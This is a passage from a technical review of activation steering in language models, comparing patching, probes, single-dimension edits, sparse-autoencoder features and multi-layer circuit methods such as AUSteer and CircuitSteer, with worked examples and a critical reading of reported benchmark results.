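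Scoring the full response may add less than it seems to, because most of the score could come from the first few tokens. Each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the saved answer, so once those include "River without end", the model will assign a high probability to further verse with or without the patch. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave open whether a single-token score would pick the same heads.

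### Attribution patching and knockouts

Patching every head separately takes a lot of computation. With 1,024 heads and 50 pairs of prompts, there are 51,200 patched cases to score. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the outcome as a linear function of each head's output:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_z f \cdot (z^+ - z), \qquad f = \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid x)}{\pi(r^- \mid x)}$$

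The gradient gives the change in $f$ per unit of movement in each dimension, and $z^+ - z$ gives the movement. If $f$ rises by 2 per unit in one dimension and falls by 1 per unit in another, and the verse prompt moves the head by 3 and 1 in those dimensions, the estimate is $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. (The paper prints the difference as $z - z^+$. Taken literally, that would put the least useful heads first, so it is probably a misprint.)

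The researchers count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 150 passes for 50 pairs. They note that the estimate is less reliable in the first and last layers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) separately compared the two kinds of patching on Llama 3.1 70B, using a task with one-token answers. It found a correlation of 0.983 between them and a 95% overlap in their top 20 heads. For longer answers, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies attribution patching at each position of the response and averages the results.

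A knockout sets the head's output to zero instead of its value from the verse run:

$$\mathrm{IE}_0 = \log \pi(r^+ \mid x,\, z \leftarrow 0) - \log \pi(r^- \mid x,\, z \leftarrow 0)$$

Zeroing a head during a prose prompt measures how much the head was keeping the model on the prose answer. A head that is nearly inactive on prose prompts but strongly active on verse prompts could be an excellent target, yet zeroing it during a prose prompt would change almost nothing. Zeroing also understates a head's role when backup heads compensate for its loss, as *HydraHead* (2026) describes.

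Ranking heads by changing one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that the heads it selected were critical as a group, even if single-head patching would not flag each of them. It makes sense to test the selected heads together before relying on them, as *HydraHead* does. *HydraHead* also saves computation by patching whole layers first and examining single heads only in the layers that matter. In its retrieval task, the ranking was stable after about six examples.

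### How the rankings compared

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared five ways of ranking heads: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts, ITI's probes, and random order. They steered each of three models (SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B) toward three behaviors: refusing harmless requests, criticizing a haiku that the user says they love, and answering in verse.

Each behavior had 50 pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, such as "love" and "hate" in the user's opinion of the haiku. The researchers also tried three edits. The first adds a difference-in-means vector, the second overwrites a head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, and the third, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), is a trained edit. They steered 12 shares of the heads (1% to 10%, 50% and 100%) at ten strengths, for a total of $5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 12 \times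 10 = 16{,}200$ settings. A response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the behavior, relevance and fluency.

| Ranking method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random heads | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

Because the two patching methods scored equally, practitioners can use the one that needs far less computation. Knockouts did no better than chance. An earlier workshop version from July 2025, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, reported that all three causal variants beat the baselines, but the February 2026 paper withdraws that claim for knockouts.

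These averages cover the whole grid of strengths and head counts, including edits too weak to work and edits strong enough to ruin the text, so they are not the success rates to expect after tuning. A high average means that a ranking works over many settings. The averages slightly understate the gaps between rankings because one setting in 12 steers every head, where all five rankings choose the same heads.

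The best causal ranking succeeded on 94% to 100% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and behavior. The exception was refusal on SOLAR, at 64%. These figures are for difference-in-means vectors at the best setting that used fewer than 10% of the heads. Knockouts had a poor average but gave the best result in two of the nine combinations. The table of best settings leaves out probes and random heads, so it doesn't show how much of patching's advantage over them remains after tuning.

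### Where probes won

The SOLAR results show how much the comparison depends on the edit. They are again averages over the 120 combinations of strength and head count.

| Behavior and edit | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, added vector | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse, overwriting | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Criticism, added vector | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
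| Criticism, overwriting | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Criticism, trained edit | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Refusal, added vector | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

For verse, heads chosen by patching did three times as well as heads chosen by probes when the edit added a vector, but less than half as well when it overwrote the heads' outputs. The second result is surprising because patching also overwrites outputs. The difference in strength may explain part of it. Patching gives a head an output it produces on another prompt, while overwriting at a strength of 5 gives it five times its average output.

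For each edit, the researchers tested whether at least one causal ranking did significantly better than each baseline. The table groups their results by baseline, and each cell covers nine combinations of model and behavior.

| Edit | Beat probes | Beat random heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 94% |
| Overwriting | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 78% |
| Trained edit | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 44% |

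The 94% figure therefore includes some easy wins over random heads. Patching still clearly beat probes when the edit added a vector, except for refusal on OLMo. When the edit overwrote instead, patching beat probes only slightly more than half the time. The choice of heads mattered much less for trained edits, probably because training can adapt the edit to the chosen heads.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Each compares two rankings over 120 settings that are far from independent, because they reuse the same 50 prompts and the same two lists of heads. The number of models and behaviors on which patching won is better evidence than the very small p-values.

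### Steering every head instead

Selecting heads could improve results only slightly for sycophancy on the original prompts, because steering a random 3% of heads could already succeed every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also added the difference-in-means vector to every head at a strength of 1. On some models and behaviors this worked as well as steering selected heads at higher strengths, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant.

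Steering fewer heads did not protect the model's general abilities either. MMLU scores tended to fall most when the heads were chosen by the causal rankings that found the smallest effective sets, while steering every head at a strength of 1 often succeeded and lowered MMLU scores only slightly. The difference is probably due to steering strength. The best settings for selected heads used strengths of 6 to 10, and steering a few heads strongly can do more damage than steering all of them weakly. Weak steering of every head is therefore a useful baseline for anyone who selects heads to limit side effects.

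### Transfer to new data

The success rates above come from the same 50 pairs that the researchers used to rank the heads and build the vectors. They then tested the best causal ranking for each model and behavior, with difference-in-means vectors, on 300 samples from other datasets.

| Behavior | New prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless requests from Alpaca | 40% to 80% |
| Verse | Creative writing prompts from Reddit | 20% to 80% |
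| Less sycophancy | Experts stating opinions about language technology | 10% to 30% |

Sycophancy was the easiest behavior to steer on the original prompts but the hardest on new ones. Every original pair contrasted "I love this haiku" with "I hate this haiku", so the method may have found heads that respond to a user's feelings about a poem, which may not be the heads that make a model agree with an expert. The vectors may also have transferred poorly, because the researchers built a separate one for each token position, and positions in a fixed haiku template have no natural counterpart in a different kind of prompt. The researchers did not test probe-selected heads on the new data, so it is unknown whether causally selected heads transfer better than those.

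Heads chosen by their direct effect on the output have sometimes transferred well to other datasets. Dutta and colleagues chose heads, directions and a steering strength on GSM8K and used them unchanged on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.6% to 80.4% for Qwen3-4B. When they chose the settings on MATH-500 and tested on the harder problems of HARP, Qwen gained 13.7 points but Llama only 1.2.

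Tallini and colleagues tested a larger change of setting. They chose heads and built vectors using toxic comments written by people, then used them to reduce toxicity in a model's own answers. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the share of toxic answers from 23.7% to 3.6%, while an edit at every layer, built from the same comments, reduced it to 9.4%. Neither group compared its heads with probe-selected heads on the new data, but their results suggest that a small set of selected heads need not transfer poorly.

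### Heads that influence and heads that encode

Opiełka and colleagues compared activation patching with a measure of what a head encodes, though not with ITI's probes. They ranked the heads of four Llama and Qwen models by each method, using patching as in the antonym example. The other measure gave a high score to heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts expressed the same relation, such as "opposite of", even if one prompt was in English and the other in French or in multiple-choice form.

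The two rankings shared between zero and four of their top 20 heads, depending on the model. They were still related, since in Llama 3.1 8B they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

The researchers tested steering on prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of translation into French. Models usually continued with a translation, and the researchers tried to make them return to the first relation. They summed the average outputs of the selected heads into one vector and added it to the residual stream at the last token. The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B when the first relation was antonyms and the last word was "salty".

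| Prompts used to build the vector | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by encoding |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French | "su", a French word fragment, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Heads chosen by patching steered more strongly when the vector came from prompts in the same format as the test. Heads chosen by encoding had smaller effects but were more consistent when the format changed. The encoding heads did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already present but not to introduce one.

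The heads chosen by patching still carried the format along with the relation, even though their patching scores were averaged over all three formats. It is therefore safer to build the vector from prompts in the format where it will be used. The experiment is limited as evidence about which heads to edit, because the edit went into the residual stream. It compared the information that two sets of heads supply, not the effect of editing those heads in place.

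Pinier and colleagues removed heads instead of steering them. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the largest patching effects lowered accuracy by 43 points more than removing random heads. Removing heads ranked by how well they encoded the abstract pattern lowered it by at most 21 points more than random removal, even when a larger share was removed. So heads that encode the pattern contribute, but patching finds the ones the model depends on most. However, the poor results for knockouts show that a head the model depends on is not necessarily a good one to steer. Comparing patching and probes on new prompts, with steering strength tuned separately for each, would be more informative for steering.

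## Steering single dimensions and sparse features

An attention head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat is 128 numbers wide, and most head-level methods move all of them together. There are two ways to be more selective. One is to edit single dimensions of an activation. The other is to edit along a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. (LocUS took a step in this direction when it confined its edits to word-related directions within each head.)

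### What one dimension does

A head's raw output $z$ enters the residual stream through the output matrix $W$, and the product is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

$$Wz = \sum_i z_i\, W_{:,i}$$

Changing $z_i$ therefore adds more or less of one fixed vector, column $i$, to the stream. Each dimension's vector raises the scores of its own set of tokens and lowers the scores of others. Feng and colleagues use this decomposition to explain the opposite effects they found within a single head.

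One example is head 7 in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, tested on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56% with ITI and to 73.70% with SADI, which scales activations instead of adding a fixed vector. Steering dimension 84 alone gave 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful dimensions to those four lowered it.

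The lead over SADI is less impressive than it looks, because dimension 84 was the best of about 32 that the researchers tried. They seem to have chosen it using the evaluation data, since the unsteered accuracy matches the figure for the full test set of 3,270 questions. Suppose steering a useless dimension changes 5% of the answers, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. The net effect then has a standard deviation of about 13 questions, or 0.4 percentage points, and the best of 32 such dimensions would gain about 0.8 points by luck, which is roughly the lead over SADI. Luck of this size can't explain the 4-point gain over no steering.

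It is also unclear what the edit improved. Feng and colleagues show that steering dimension 84 promotes "yes" and suppresses "no" on one question whose answer is "yes", but a general preference for "yes" would have the same effect. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would settle this.

### How AUSteer selects and scales dimensions

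Trying every dimension is impractical, so AUSteer, the method Feng and colleagues propose, scores them from contrast pairs. For each pair, it checks whether the dimension's value is higher in the positive or the negative example. With $r^+$ the share of pairs where the positive example is higher and $r^-$ the share where it is lower, the score is

$$s = \max(r^+, r^-)$$

Here are two invented dimensions on five pairs. Each entry is the positive value minus the negative value.

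| Dimension | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| B | +4.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Ranking by average difference would put B first because of one extreme pair. AUSteer counts pairs instead, and ranks A first because A is higher in four of the five. Raw differences tend to grow with depth, so counting also makes dimensions from different layers comparable.

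AUSteer then multiplies each selected value by a factor that depends on its score:

$$x_i' = (1 + \gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha r_i^+ & \text{if } r_i^+ > r_i^- \\ -\alpha r_i^- & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, dimension A has $\gamma = 8$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 4.5. Dimension B has $\gamma = -6$, so 0.5 becomes −2.5. Feng and colleagues describe the rule as preserving the sign of the activation, but that is true only of promoted dimensions. Their best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100, at which any selected dimension with a negative $\gamma$ changes sign and grows in magnitude. Promotion can also move a dimension in the wrong direction. If a dimension is usually −0.5 in positive examples and −0.8 in negative ones, the rule makes it more negative. The method still works, but anyone adapting it should check the signs of the selected dimensions.

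### Results with at most 100 dimensions

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three commonsense and two mathematics benchmarks. AUSteer edited at most 100 numbers per token, either in the attention heads or in the MLPs. ITI and SADI edited between 2 and 64 whole heads.

| Model | No steering | ITI | SADI | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
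| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

The choice of dimensions matters. On Gemma, steering random dimensions gave 79.1%, less than a percentage point above no steering. Ranking by average difference gave 83.1%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing dimensions that separate the pairs, and little from counting instead of averaging. Steering too many dimensions lowers accuracy. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, LLaMA2 scored 70.8% without steering, 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions, 77.2% with 200, and 70.8% with 1,000.

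AUSteer keeps most of its gain when its settings don't come from the evaluation data. It picks dimensions from contrast pairs, but users still have to choose how many to steer and how strongly, and the paper doesn't say which examples the full search for these settings used. When Feng and colleagues searched on only 100 validation examples, the MLP version on LLaMA2 averaged 61.0% instead of 61.3%, which keeps 94% of the improvement over no steering. Users also have to choose between steering heads and MLPs. Always using MLPs would beat SADI on all three models, but the lead on Qwen would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.7.

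### Features that detect and features that write

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z_j$, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds $h$ from the active ones:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many features active. A common version for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 16,384 features for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. To steer with feature $j$, one adds a multiple of its direction $d_j$ to the stream or fixes its activation $z_j$ at a chosen value. This generally changes all 2,304 numbers, but only along one direction, whereas editing a single dimension changes just one number.

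The features come without labels, so researchers usually name them by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. These names describe what the encoder detects, but they don't establish what later layers will do when $d_j$ appears in the stream. For example, a feature may detect that the current word is "primary", and later layers may use it to predict "school".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a feature that behaves this way. It activates on "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". Another feature, in a later layer, promotes the word "hair" without activating on it. Steering with it at moderate strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

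They measure the two roles separately. Both scores start from the 20 tokens whose unembedding vectors best match $d_j$. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{|V|}\right) p$$

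where $p$ is the token's probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is the rise in $P$ over the unsteered model. In practice it is close to the token's probability after steering, because any token with a noticeable probability ranks near the top of a large vocabulary. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has scores of 0 and 0.81.

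Few of the sampled features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. The few features that scored high on both make poor steering targets. For example, one with high scores for "contact" made the model write about "lenses", the word that often follows.

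Dropping features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of target words in short continuations from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular, because the score measures how strongly a feature promotes the same 20 tokens that the test counts. AxBench is a more independent check.

### AxBench and the revisions to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published descriptions of autoencoder features, so each had a matching feature. A language model judged the answers using the harmonic score that SteerScope later adopted. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.165 for autoencoder features.

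They also tried replacing the described feature with whichever feature best separated labeled examples of the concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with attention heads, better detection did not improve steering, and the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on the 9-billion-parameter model and kept only features with a high enough output score. In the table, LoRA is a light form of retraining, and ReFT-r1 is a steering vector trained on labeled examples.

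| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, original test | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means, original test | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder feature, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder feature, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

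Much of the reported two- to threefold improvement came from the rerun itself, which used a different judge and probably different instructions. Within the rerun, the filter improved scores by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, while the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. The filter may also discard the feature for a concept someone wants to steer. A fair test would run difference-in-means vectors on the concepts whose features passed, with the same judge.

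In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the features' labels were part of the problem. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts, such as "baseball", and matched each tag to a feature that was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag. On several forums, the matched features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but overall still worse than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, so some of the gain came from easier concepts.

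Their pipeline included an output-score filter, but removing it made only a modest difference. This complicates Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which features steer well. The two findings may be compatible, because a feature that stays active throughout a post about baseball probably represents the topic, while one that peaks on a single word may represent only that word. If so, activation data can help identify good steering features when it comes from whole texts, and the output score matters most when the labels are poor.

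A third revision applies to steering with many features at once. An autoencoder often splits one concept into several similar features, and a ranking may find only some of them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the top 50 features from a ranking and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these random sets steered better than the top 100. Their method therefore adds the nearest neighbors of the top-ranked features and gives less weight to less similar neighbors.

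On Llama 2 7B, a plain difference-in-means vector changed sentiment successfully 45.0% of the time. A vector built from the features with the largest average differences reached 59.7%, and adding neighbors raised that to 62.7%, with some loss of fluency. The ranking in AxBench therefore doesn't hold in every setting. On Gemma 2 2B the advantage was smaller, and in a test where the prompt contradicted the model's stored knowledge, the plain vector scored 60.3% and the feature-based ones scored 58.5% to 59.8%.

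### Controlling the output language

Language is a good target for steering with a single feature because it is easy to detect and affects nearly every output word. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they took the three features whose activations differed most between the languages, then steered with one at a time on 500 English prompts. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the intended language.

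| Method | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 97.8 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| Prompt | 35.6 | 59.8 | 78.6 | 62.6 |

The steered outputs stayed about as close in meaning to the prompt as a second unsteered English answer was to the first. Steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers. But Chou and colleagues selected the best feature using the same 500 prompts on which they report its results, and they compared steering only with a short prompt asking the model to generate in the target language. The result shows that steering one direction can switch the language, but it doesn't show that steering works better than a good prompt.

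*CLaS-Bench* (2026) makes a broader comparison, across 32 languages on Llama 3.1 8B. Its score combines use of the right language with relevance. Difference-in-means vectors averaged 84.5, edits to language-specific neurons 80.1, and the two prompts about 67. A difference vector computed over all the features of an autoencoder averaged only 42.3. It scored 85.4 for Chinese but 11.3 for Vietnamese, where the plain vector scored 96.9. Steering in feature space can therefore control language less well than a simple vector does, though this doesn't refute the single-feature result, since the edit and the model were different.

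Overwriting raw dimensions can also switch the output language, but it takes more of them. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) overwrites about 400 of the 4,096 dimensions in one layer, using only 50 sentences to choose them. On Llama 2 7B, raising the number of dimensions from 50 to 400 produced the target language more often but lowered translation quality. The sets for Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 dimensions, compared with about 39 expected by chance, so a dimension chosen for one language is often used for another.

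### When a finer target is worse

Feature steering requires an autoencoder for the right model and layer. Feng and colleagues could include an autoencoder-based method for only one of their three main models. Wu and colleagues had to use autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to steer the instruction-tuned version. Chou and colleagues swept over layers, which requires an autoencoder at every layer, and they note that training a full set for a larger model would be expensive. AUSteer needs only contrast pairs, and processing 1,000 of them for one task took about 15 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

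The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2026), cited by Jørgensen and Hansen, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes. A feature number is therefore meaningful for only one autoencoder, and anyone who switches to a new version must select features again. The model may still represent a concept even if a search finds no feature for it. Raw dimensions are part of the model itself, so they don't depend on an autoencoder, but a single dimension can help represent several concepts. *LangFIR* (2026) cites this overlap as a reason neuron-based language steering can be unreliable.

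The most basic problem with steering a single feature is that the behavior may be spread over many. Suppose the ideal steering direction is an equal mix of nine perpendicular features of length one. Each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{9} = 1/3$ with the ideal direction. To move the residual stream one unit along that direction with a single feature, we need a strength of 3, which also moves it $\sqrt{3^2 - 1^2} \approx 2.8$ units sideways. Features split from one concept usually overlap, so the sideways movement is often smaller, but a single feature can still produce mostly unintended change.

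This probably makes single features a poor choice for broad dispositions such as sycophancy, which may have no one feature that covers them. Even for language, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) concludes from tests on seven models that the compact directions that can control it are part of a broader representation. Adding neighboring features recovers some of what a single feature misses within a layer, but a behavior that builds up over several layers needs features linked across those layers.

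## Steering circuits that span several layers

A circuit consists of components and the connections that carry one component's output to another. A ranked list of heads or features leaves out these connections, but a head can influence the answer only through a later head, and the list wouldn't show that.

### What the connections add

The best-known small circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarizes the roles that a 2022 analysis assigned to the heads, which it numbers by layer and then by head:

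- Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" back to the first and write information about its position into the residual stream.
- S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, use this information to turn later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes another group of heads, negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) lists heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10 as S-inhibition heads and finds that a circuit built from sparse features has closely matching parts.

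Direct logit attribution would score the name movers high because they write "Mary" into the residual stream. It would score the S-inhibition heads low, although they largely determine which name the name movers copy. Amplifying a name mover should strengthen whichever name it attends to, while weakening the S-inhibition heads should make the name movers attend more to "John" and promote the wrong name.

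### How researchers find a circuit

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task was copying. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The procedure had five steps:

1. Define the units. Here they were attention heads and MLPs, with a connection from each component to every later one that takes in its output.
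2. Pair each normal input with a corrupted one that removes the reason for the behavior. The researchers replaced the second "A B C" with random tokens.
3. Patch one connection at a time, so that only the receiving component gets the signal from the corrupted input.
4. Prune the connection if patching it changes the model's next-token probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, then go on to the next.
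5. Test what remains. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task with every other connection corrupted, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is corrupted.

In the largest model, this kept about 2.8% of 80,581 connections. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Corrupting only the circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest.

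The whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours. Gradient methods save computation by estimating the effect of every connection at once, as attribution patching does for heads. Zhang and colleagues advise treating these estimates as proposals and testing the retained connections by intervention. They also warn that a circuit depends on the input pairs and output measure used to find it.

Makou and colleagues found a problem with the way many studies test circuits, which is to keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, even connections that the search pruned. In their experiments, this raised the accuracy of the circuits' shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

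Adding a vector to a head's output changes what the head sends along all its connections, so the edit also reaches components outside the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the IOI circuit shares most of its components with a circuit for naming the color of an object. Steering the IOI heads could therefore disturb the color task even if the circuit was identified correctly. Avoiding this would require editing a single connection, which the methods below don't do.

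### Linking sparse features across layers

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build a circuit from sparse autoencoder features and steer several layers at once. Their method links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then scores each link by how specific it is to the behavior:

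$$S = P(\text{link} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{link} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

A link present in 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.30. A link present in 90% of both scores 0, and the method drops it. The 30 highest-scoring links form the circuit. In each layer $\ell$, the method averages the directions $d_{\ell,i}$ of the $n_\ell$ features that belong to at least one of these links,

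$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_i d_{\ell,i}$$

and adds $\lambda v_\ell$ to the residual stream, with the same strength $\lambda$ in every layer. The researchers say that averaging keeps the effect of $\lambda$ consistent however many features a layer contributes. That holds only if the features point in similar directions. The average of $n$ perpendicular directions of length one has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a layer with 16 such features would get half the push of a layer with four.

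The links are weaker evidence of a circuit than patched connections. The researchers used autoencoders only at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, so the "next" layer is six layers later. A cosine of 0.10 is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in that model, but the two directions are still 84 degrees apart. Two features can also be active together and point the same way because the residual stream carries one vector forward, without any component computing one from the other. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions are only "candidate indicators" of causal influence and that they have not shown any individual link to be causal. They rely instead on the effects of steering.

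The tests of the method used two toxicity datasets, expressions of anger, and multiple-choice questions that invite sycophancy. The table shows how much each edit lowered the average probability of the unwanted behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1. "None" means that no tested strength lowered this probability by at least 0.02 while keeping perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value.

| Model and behavior | Difference in means, one layer | Difference in means, several layers | ITI | CircuitSteer |
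|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity (web text) | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity (comments) | none | none | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.230 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | none | none | none | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity (web text) | 0.090 | 0.114 | none | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity (comments) | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
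| Llama 3.1 8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | none | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | none | none | 0.356 | 0.156 |

CircuitSteer matched or beat the one-layer vector in all eight cases, and it was the only method with a usable setting in every case. However, ITI had larger effects in four of the five cases where it worked. Some of CircuitSteer's gains are also small in practice. In two of the five examples where steering reduced sycophancy most, the model answered "Disagree" both before and after steering, and only the probability of that answer changed.

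The difference-in-means baselines were also at a disadvantage because Saadatinia and colleagues applied them in the last three layers of each model, where little computation remains for an edit to influence.

### Do the links help?

The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. This table uses the same measure, with one fixed strength per model and web text for toxicity.

| Variant | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
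|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment condition | none | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links with opposed directions | none | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection instead of an autoencoder | none | 0.062 | none | none |
| One layer only | none | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that learned features, alignment and multiple layers are all necessary, but only the first column clearly supports this. For sycophancy on Llama, steering one layer worked better than the full method and raised perplexity by 4% instead of 49%. On Gemma's toxicity test, the method worked better without the alignment condition. The Llama toxicity scores are hard to interpret because both the full method and the one-layer variant reduced perplexity to 12% of its original value. Very low perplexity can be a sign of repetitive text.

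The researchers also applied difference-in-means vectors at CircuitSteer's own layers on Gemma. This lowered toxicity by up to 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's best reduction of 0.113, but only two of seven strengths kept perplexity in the accepted range, compared with all seven for CircuitSteer. For sycophancy, no nonzero strength of the difference-in-means vectors kept perplexity in that range. The researchers credit alignment for CircuitSteer's wider usable range. But the number of usable strengths also depends on the length of the vectors, since halving a vector's length halves the size of the intervention at every strength. Testing both methods over strength ranges that change the residual stream by equal amounts would separate the two explanations.

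CircuitSteer preserved fluency better than difference-in-means edits did, according to a language model that judged toxicity and fluency together. In Qwen3.5-27B, with settings carried over from the smaller models, it also reduced toxicity more than those edits at three of four strengths. Finding a circuit from 500 examples takes about 38 seconds on Gemma, so anyone who already has the autoencoders can easily compare the method with steering at a well-chosen single layer.

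### Steering with answer-token directions

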